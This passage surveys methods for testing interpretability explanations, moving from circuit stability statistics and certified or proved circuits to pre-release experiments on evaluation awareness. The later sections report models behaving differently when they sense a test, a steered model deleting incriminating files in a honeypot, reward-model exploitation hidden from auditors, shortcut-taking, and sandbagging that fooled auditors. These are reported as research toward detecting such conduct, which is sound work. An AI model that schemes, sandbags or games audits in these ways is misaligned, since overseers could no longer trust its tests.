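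Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations met this threshold, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where every sample gave the same circuit. The next best had an index of 0.69.

A circuit can miss this threshold even when the tester knows every average effect quite precisely, because the search turns tiny differences in scores into a yes or no for each edge. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, each with an independent standard error of 0.05, and the circuit has room for only one of them. The weaker edge will score higher in about 39 percent of samples. Now suppose a circuit has room for 10 edges, 8 are clearly strong enough, and many nearly equal edges could fill the other 2 places. If two samples fill those places with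 different edges, the index is 0.67, even though both circuits contain the same 8 important edges.

Changing the method could have even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found by seven versions of the search with the median circuit. For names, one version's circuit had an overlap of 0.071 (1 shared edge between circuits of 6 and 9 edges). For years, another version's had an overlap of 0.086 (3 shared edges between circuits of 28 and 10). All seven circuits for names described the model poorly, each giving a different answer from the model on at least 69 percent of inputs, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how much accurate circuits would differ.

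Low overlap also doesn't prove that two circuits work differently, since several explanations can fit the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. Its experiments varied how common the words in the prompts were. The edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that a circuit will stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset.

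The bootstrap is easy to misuse. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 small changed from helping to hurting, or the reverse, across ten samples of prompts about names. They kept only edges whose score was reliably positive or negative, using the interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the bootstrap scores) / √(number of bootstrap samples).

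The standard deviation of the bootstrap scores already estimates the standard error, so the division is a mistake if the interval is meant to show uncertainty about the effect. With ten bootstrap samples, the division makes the interval about 3.2 times too narrow, and a researcher could make the interval as narrow as they liked by resampling the same prompts more often. The filter still worked for choosing edges, since it raised the score that rewards task performance on the validation data in all six combinations of model and task.

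### Stating and measuring an average effect

Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), which Asiaee published in July 2026, computes a confidence interval for the score of an existing circuit or other explanation. The tester first declares which inputs and interventions the score averages over, as in the estimand θ in the first section, and the interval applies only to those. For example, an interval for one head's effect when the rest of the model is unchanged does not cover that head's effect after another head changes, which Kadu and colleagues had to measure separately.

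The tester then chooses a score between 0 and 1. For a simplified model, the score can be 1 when the model and the network disagree after matching interventions and 0 when they agree. Fidelity is then 1 minus the average score. For activation patching, the score is the recovery, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. This clipping changes what the tester measures. Recoveries of 0.6 and 1.4 average 1.0 before clipping and 0.8 after. It also gives a component that pushes the network away from the right answer the same score as one that does nothing.

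If the tester fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

average score ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. Solving for n gives the number of tests needed for a half-width of ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. A half-width of 0.05 requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests, and a half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the network, although each test takes more compute in a larger one.

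Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, even when every score is either 0 or 1, so its intervals are wider than necessary when scores vary little. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation needs only 62 tests for a half-width of 0.05, but it can fail badly when a sample happens to contain none of the rare low scores.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

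In practice, testers look at results as they arrive. A tester who checks after every 100 tests and stops at the first favourable interval has many chances to be misled by a lucky run, so the true chance of error is higher than 5 percent. A confidence sequence avoids this by providing intervals that are all correct together with a probability of at least 95 percent. The simplest version in CIF divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. After n tests, it uses Hoeffding's formula with

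δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

instead of δ. These amounts add up to δ over all n, so the tester can look at any time and stop for any reason. The price is a wider interval. A half-width of 0.05 now takes 4,172 tests instead of 738.

A second version, based on betting, is much cheaper when the scores vary little. To find out whether the true average could be m, the tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, after each score B, multiplies it by

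1 + λ(B − m).

The tester sets the stake λ before seeing the score. If the average is m, the bet is fair and the capital does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the capital reaches 20, the tester rules out m. The interval contains every value that the tester has not ruled out.

Suppose a simplified model agrees with the network on every test, and the tester wants to rule out a fidelity of 0.90. Each agreement scores 1, which is 0.1 above that fidelity. At the largest stake Asiaee allows, 0.5, each test multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. When Asiaee compared a network with an exact copy of itself, betting took 64 tests and the Hoeffding sequence took 889. Betting took slightly more than 62 because the stakes start at zero.

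### Looking for failures without biasing the average

A tester who finds a failure will want to try similar interventions, but doing so makes failures look more common than they are. CIF corrects for this by weighting the scores. The tester draws the next intervention from the declared distribution with probability 1 − α, and from a distribution that concentrates on suspected weaknesses with probability α. Each score's weight is the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the mixture of the two.

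Suppose 10 percent of the declared interventions are risky, half of the risky ones fail, and the others never fail. The true failure rate is then 5 percent. If α is 0.5 and the second distribution contains only risky interventions, 55 percent of the tests will be risky and 27.5 percent of all tests will fail. Each risky test has a weight of 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, so the weighted failure rate is 27.5 percent × 0.18, which is again 5 percent.

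The weights can reach 1/(1 − α), and large weights make the estimate noisier. In Asiaee's experiments, the added noise outweighed the benefits. Showing that a poor simplified model had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with sampling that learned from earlier failures. Certifying a good one at 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively. These figures come from five runs of each kind and do not measure how many different failures each method found, although finding different failures is the main reason to concentrate on weaknesses.

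### Comparing explanations and scanning many components

To compare two explanations, the tester can run both on the same inputs and interventions and calculate an interval for the difference. Tests that are hard for both then largely cancel out. Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying a network, and one disagreed with the network 3.3 percentage points less often than the other. The Hoeffding interval for that difference was ±6.7 points, too wide to show which was better, but the betting interval was ±1.6 points, which excludes zero and so identifies the better one for those tests.

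Scanning many components causes another problem. If a tester calculates separate 95 percent intervals for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, about 7 of them can be expected to miss the true effect. The head with the highest score is also likely to owe part of its lead to luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons, so δ becomes 0.05/144 for each head. A half-width of 0.05 then takes

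ln(2 × 144 / 0.05) / 0.005 = 1,732 tests per head,

or 249,408 patched runs for the whole scan. All 144 intervals are then correct together with a probability of at least 95 percent, even if the heads share prompts.

The number of tests per component grows slowly with the number of components. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers an autoencoder with 32,000 features. The same formula gives 2,813 tests per feature, or about 90 million runs for the whole scan. If none of the features mattered, testing at the 5 percent level without a correction would produce about 1,600 false discoveries.

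The paper instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported. At a rate of 5 percent, a list of 200 features should contain at most about 10 false ones on average. This suits a search for promising features, which the tester can check afterwards by intervening on them, but it works less well for a safety claim where a single false entry would matter.

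### Results on MNIST and GPT-2

Asiaee first applied CIF to a network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 98 percent accuracy. He simplified a layer of 512 units in several ways, then swapped activations between images in the original and simplified networks and checked whether their answers matched. The table shows results for a simplified layer of 256 units. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped.

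| How the layer was simplified | Fidelity, 50% swaps | Fidelity, 10% swaps | Hoeffding tests | Betting tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

With 50 percent swaps, no simplified network could be certified at 0.90. The best had an interval of 0.689 ± 0.046, which is entirely below 0.90. Reporting only the result for 10 percent swaps would be accurate but would give readers too high an opinion of the simplified network. The choice of score also mattered under heavy swapping. Counting disagreements gave one simplified network a fidelity of 0.674, while measuring the distance between the two sets of probabilities gave 0.578, and the intervals did not overlap.

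The second experiment used GPT-2 small and the task of choosing between names such as John and Mary. Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 heads in corrupted runs and measured the recovery. With the betting method, every circuit passed 0.90 within 118 tests. After 2,000 tests, the intervals were about ±0.005, compared with ±0.070 for the Hoeffding method.

However, the score hardly distinguished between the circuits. Recovery was 0.964 for the circuit with three heads, 0.959 for seven, and 0.972 for thirteen. The three heads are name movers, which act late in the computation, so restoring them recovers the answer without showing how the model reached it. A narrow interval does not help a tester choose between explanations if good and incomplete ones get nearly the same score. Asiaee also does not report recovery for random sets of heads, which would show how good a score of 0.96 is.

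Asiaee tested the intervals by repeating an MNIST experiment 500 times. In the hardest version, the tester checked the interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 99 percent betting intervals contained the true fidelity in 99.2 percent of runs, the 95 percent intervals in 96.6 percent, and the 90 percent intervals in 93.0 percent. Hoeffding intervals contained it in every run, which suggests that they are wider than necessary.

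### Why a good average can hide rare failures

An average recovery of 0.97 could mean that 3 percent of prompts do not recover at all, and a confidence interval around the average would not show this.

To say something about failures, the tester has to define and count them. Suppose that failures have probability p and that n independent tests produce none. The largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

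(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 3.9 percent, so exact formulas are much better for this purpose. Even so, showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The 64 tests that certified a fidelity of 0.90 would miss a failure of that frequency more than 99 percent of the time.

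Failures may also be concentrated in one group of users, so a tester may need a separate bound for each group. If a model serves speakers of 20 languages, bounding the failure rate at 1 percent in each language takes about 300 tests per language with no failures, or about 600 per language if all 20 bounds must hold together.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high average score can hide a well-known circuit's failure to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. The circuit consists of 26 heads in GPT-2 small and is used for choosing the right name. In one test, its faithfulness was 0.956, and it agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model answered correctly. But it chose the wrong name on only 15.2 percent of the prompts where the model did. Three circuits found by automatic searches reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 percent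 of the errors, even though those searches were set up to match the model's outputs rather than the right answers.

Part of the reason could be that the model makes most of its mistakes when it is nearly undecided, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had been equally uncertain about. For the circuits that choose names, a gap between the two remained in every case.

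They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered wrongly, adding these heads raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent. Agreement on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced about 137 more errors but lost about 106 correct answers, so its overall agreement with the model rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. A tester who looked only at overall agreement would hardly have noticed how many more of the model's errors the larger circuit reproduced.

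A tester can avoid this by declaring the model's errors as a separate input distribution and reporting an interval for them. With 225 errors, the original circuit's 14.2 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 19 percent, narrow enough to show that the circuit cannot explain most of the model's mistakes.

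## 2024 to 2026: explanations with mathematical guarantees

A confidence interval applies to inputs drawn at random, so even a thousand tests without a failure do not rule out rare failures. A proof shows that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that random tests would almost never reach. Proofs therefore suit cases when a single failure is serious or when someone is deliberately looking for failures. They do not cover other properties or inputs outside the set.

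Researchers use the word "certified" for several kinds of result.

| Kind of claim | What it covers | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated | An average over a stated distribution, such as a circuit's mean score | An unlucky sample, for example 5 percent of the time |
| Certified by sampling | Every case in a stated set, such as all datasets within five edits of the original | An unlucky sample during the calculation, for example 0.1 percent of the time |
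| Proved | Every case in a stated set, such as all images very close to a given photograph | A mistake in the proof or the software, or rounding in computer arithmetic |

The fidelities that Asiaee certified are estimates in this sense.

### How understanding a model shortens a proof

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models were right on 99.92 percent of them on average. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs.

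The models solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Because attention takes a weighted average, a list with several different smaller numbers is no harder than the hardest list with only one of them. Gross and colleagues used this in a proof that only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

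Even shorter proofs examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each. Suppose a score is the sum of y from one part and −y from another, where y lies between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but adding the worst cases gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the first occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. Moving −y into the first part before taking the worst case gives the correct score of 0. A similar rearrangement doubled the accuracy that one short proof could guarantee.

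| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Examine parts separately, with the trick | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Examine parts separately, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

All four rows describe the same nearly perfect models, so a guarantee of 70 percent reflects a weak proof. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were better when the simplified account of attention was closer to what the model computes, so a proof can test an explanation. This test is stricter than ordinary ablation, which replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with zeros, averages or samples, because a proof has to assume the worst possible values. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

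The same strictness makes larger models difficult to handle. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices one by one, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. If an error could at worst double in each layer, a guarantee would have to allow for 4,096-fold growth over 12 layers, even if such errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel.

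### Joining a circuit to its full model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with its network throughout a region of inputs. The region around an image contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The requirement is

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ, for every image z in the region,

where both scores are logits for the correct class. The proof comes from a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full model into a single network with a shared input and two outputs. The verifier then looks for an image on which the outputs differ by more than δ.

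Take a network with one input,

y = 2 max(0, x) + 3 max(0, x − 1),

and a circuit that keeps only the first term. At x = 1 both give 2, but at x = 1.2 the network gives 3.0 and the circuit 2.4. With δ = 0.5, the circuit passes a test at x = 1 but fails on the region from 0.8 to 1.2.

On the smaller region from 0.9 to 1.1, the largest difference is 0.3, so the circuit meets the requirement. A crude verifier might fail to prove this, because it would calculate that the network's output lies between 1.8 and 2.5 and the circuit's between 1.8 and 2.2, which allows a difference of up to 0.7. If it splits the region at x = 1 and repeats the calculation, the differences are at most 0.2 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half, and the proof succeeds. Real verifiers calculate tighter ranges, but they also split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size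 of the network.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and remove a component only if the verifier proves that the rest still meets the requirement. They compared this with a heuristic search that checks agreement on three images but not in the regions around them.

| Task | Components in the network | ε | Heuristic circuits that hold throughout the region (%) | Size, heuristic | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit (seconds) |
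|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 |

The heuristic search took less than a second. The method guarantees that the proved circuits all hold throughout their regions, and they are only slightly larger.

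A heuristic search that also tested altered images would be a stronger baseline than one that uses only three images. The tolerance δ was also generous, at 2 logits for digits and CIFAR-10 and 5 for traffic signs. It applied only to the correct class, so a circuit could pass even if it scored another class higher. When Hadad and colleagues required digit circuits to score the correct class well above the runner-up, 73 percent of the heuristic circuits passed. Larger regions also make the circuits less useful as explanations because they require more neurons. With ε at 0.05, a proved digit circuit needed an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

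They also prove agreement under patching, where the circuit runs on a fixed image while the components outside it may take any activations that an image in the region could produce. Circuits found by setting outside components to zero or to their averages passed this test in 33 to 63 percent of cases. Finding a proved circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes. Because the region surrounds the same image, the outside components keep nearly their original activations. This is much milder than patching from a different image, and a circuit can pass while omitting a very important component. In one run that combined both requirements, the search removed every component.

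### Proving that a circuit is as small as possible

A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a network computes a − b + c, where a, b and c all equal the input x, so its output is x. Removing a or c changes the output to 0, and removing b changes it to 2x. The search therefore keeps all three, even though c alone gives the right output.

Hadad and colleagues proved that the search avoids this trap if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. That property holds when a circuit must pass the input and patching tests together, the patching region includes the input region, and any combination of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. The last condition is strict. Grant and colleagues showed that a convex set of natural states meets it only if the set is a box. The guarantee of minimality therefore probably doesn't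 apply to most trained networks, although the circuit is still proved to agree with the network.

The same condition makes it possible to calculate a minimum size for any working circuit. If removing component A breaks the network, and removing B and C together also breaks it, then every working circuit needs A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. Some of the digit circuits matched their calculated minimum size.

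### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A circuit proved to match its network on some images might still have been different if the researcher had searched with other images. Anani and colleagues address this problem in *Certified Circuits*. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
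3. Include a component if the counts show that its selection rate is above a threshold τ, exclude it if its rate of non-selection is above τ, and otherwise abstain. The circuit leaves out components on which the method abstains.

Suppose someone then adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, step 1 deletes all the affected examples, and the search sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A rate above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ, so the number of edits the method can tolerate is

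r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The values used for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1. Raising p to 0.99 with the same threshold gives r = 59. The method estimates the selection rates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

The calculation guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same under these edits, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit itself as unchanged. In the image setting, one edit could lower a component's selection rate from 96 to 56 percent. Most runs would still select the component, but a tester who repeated the whole procedure would abstain and leave it out.

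In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for choosing the right name used 12.9 percent of the edges, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary search, and both answered every test prompt correctly. For giving a later year, the figures were 1 and 4 percent. The certificates cover 9 edits for names and 50 for years, but the certificate for 50 edits depends on what the program does with an empty dataset. The dataset had 100 prompts, and each run deleted each prompt with probability 0.99, so a run kept one prompt on average and about 37 percent of runs should have kept none. A component that the search selects only when it has data would then be selected in at most 63 percent of runs, well below the threshold of 90 percent.

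The method also worked on ResNet-101, a large image classifier. Storing intermediate results made 1,000 repetitions take only 2.4 times as long as one search. Certified circuits for single classes, such as crocodiles, reached 95 percent accuracy with 34 percent of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83 percent with 70 percent of them. But each circuit's accuracy counts only images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 percent. On a collection of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94 percent and the full network 7 percent, so the circuits do not describe the network faithfully.

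A stable circuit can still be wrong. A search that ignored the data and always returned the same ten components would get a certificate for any number of edits. Stability rules out only errors from the choice of examples, so a tester still needs interventions to find out whether the network uses the circuit.

### Extending the guarantees to larger models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) reports that compact proofs and verifier-based circuit searches are still limited to small models, and that they certify how a model or circuit behaves without identifying a unique true circuit. *Certified Circuits* works on larger networks because it does not analyse their equations, but for the same reason it proves nothing about their behaviour.

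In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, after rebuilding the model to make the proofs feasible. The circuit has three connections and decides whether a quotation should end with a single or a double mark. Somani replaced operations that are hard for a solver to handle, including the usual attention formula, and substituted a short program for the attention pattern of the circuit's head. In 67 seconds, a solver proved that the circuit chooses correctly on 1,280 listed prompts, and that its choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream. The proof about small changes is the solver's main contribution, since running the circuit on the prompts would have been enough to check its choices. Both results apply to the rebuilt model, and the original may choose quotation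 marks differently. For a very similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 heads.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, left the language models unchanged and verified sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the networks that researchers use to read features from activations. Replacing one word with a synonym could change most of the 20 strongest autoencoder features in GPT-2. They then used a verifier to bound the largest error that an autoencoder or transcoder could make on activations near those from reworded sentences. The method worked for single layers of models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. In GPT-2, the guaranteed limits on the error grew in later layers. The errors found through deliberate attacks also grew, so loose limits alone cannot explain the growth.

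Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to reduce the verifier's bound lowered it by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements.

Verifying a whole model in one step fails because the calculated ranges become too wide as they pass through attention and MLP layers. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and then linking the proofs. This requires every activation that one block can produce to lie inside the region verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is still about five times too small, and enlarging it makes the error harder to bound. Frontier language models have far more layers, and their layers are wider, so neither approach yet gives a guarantee about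 how such a model works as a whole.

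## 2025 and 2026: causal experiments in checks of models before release

Without such guarantees, a developer deciding whether to release a frontier language model has to rely on experiments. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Since September 2025, some of Anthropic's system cards have included experiments on activations, mainly to find out whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". A model may mention in an answer that it is being tested, or researchers may be able to detect this awareness only in the activations.

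### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The suppression experiment that Google DeepMind's team cited comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025. Anthropic's researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt stated that the assistant was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second that it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other:

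v = a(testing) − a(conversation).

They then ran the safety tests again, subtracting a multiple of v from the activations at every token:

a → a − αv.

Subtraction can do more than remove the direction v. If an activation contains 3 units of v, subtracting 5 leaves −2, a value that may never occur in normal use. The researchers chose the strength α by trial and error, looking for large effects on behaviour without badly damaging the text, and excluded garbled answers from the analysis.

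The main test used honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. The table shows the results of this test and two others.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test (%) | Misaligned actions, normal run (%) | Misaligned actions, highest rate after suppression (%) | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80 | 0 | 8–9 | About 11 |
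| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100 | 0 | A few | Over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but suppressing most of them led to misaligned actions in 5 percent of cases or fewer, and sometimes in none. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results. The control is weaker evidence about the four directions from prompt pairs, because the random features were not matched to them in length.

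The sample was small. For nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 16 percent, and zero misaligned actions in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The highest of the 14 rates is also likely to be partly due to chance.

In one honeypot, the model plays a company's assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the testing direction, it deleted the files. The researchers regard this as suggestive evidence that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the altered model deleted the files without reasoning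 about the decision, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, so the intervention may have impaired its reasoning instead.

The researchers also suppressed the directions in longer conversations, with another model as the auditor. Suppressing two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

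To find out whether the same features matter without an intervention, the researchers took ten answers from an earlier version of the model to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain little of the normal variation in behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. Its researchers could not rule out that some directions also carry information about ethics, although the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour. They also said the effect does not necessarily involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

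### From suppression to reading activations

Anthropic repeated the suppression test for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers also used a method that translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions must include the information the second copy needs. Using these descriptions during the audit, the researchers found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

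Like a probe, such a description can pick up information that the model does not use, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

A tester who reads only a model's text can miss most of the turns that show signs of awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5 percent of the model's turns in behavioural audits showed such signs only in the activations, 0.8 percent only in the text and 0.3 percent in both. Another 9.4 percent were unclear.

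Anthropic reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the model's awareness of being tested had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. It also reported significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always mention.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript for Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that activation readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos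 5.1.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the system card hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43 percent figure does not measure this effect, because a judge can see that signs of awareness came before a choice and were consistent with it, but the model might have made the same choice without the awareness. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit would test this.

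An outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large in some settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming environment that invites cheating. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. The experiment also measured the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model's own suspicions.

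### What other developers and researchers have tested

OpenAI's closest published work also changes the prompt instead of the activations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered the rate.

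Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports a similar finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in Gemini. The model's behaviour did not reliably improve when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Subtracting a single "this is a test" direction may therefore miss the most important factor, the purpose the model attributes to the test.

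Test awareness could also make a model less safe. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model might comply more readily with harmful requests if it expects no real consequences. They steered models towards and away from test awareness to measure such effects. Testers should therefore check whether test awareness makes a model more or less safe.

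Anyone with access to a model's weights can use these methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies them to six open-weight models with up to 49 billion weights, using prompt pairs such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For closed models, outsiders depend on the developer. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, could not apply steering to Claude 4.5 Haiku.

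Researchers steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress or strengthen its awareness of being evaluated. Suppressing this awareness hardly changed the model's score for self-preservation bias, but strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Without steering, only 0.8 percent of the model's answers contained words that indicated awareness, so there may have been little to suppress. When suppression has no effect, the reason may therefore be that the model had not recognised that it was being tested.

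### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody knows all the flaws of a real model, so a search that finds nothing could mean either that the model is sound or that the search was poor. Researchers can measure how good a search is by planting a flaw and seeing whether auditors who weren't told about it can find it.

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score chatbot answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read the answers, did not. The result is weak evidence that studying activations helps, because the successful teams could also search the training data, and only one team lacked access to the weights and data.

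Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly separated the advantage of access to a model's internals from that of access to its training data. They had AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

The UK AI Security Institute had less success in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Behavioural tests failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Probes were more promising, but some of the behaviour that the first team had trained into the models caused the probes to give wrong results.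 Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

In all these experiments, researchers chose the flaws. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may leave different traces, so a high detection rate on planted flaws does not show that unplanned ones would be detected as often.

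### What rules and standards ask for

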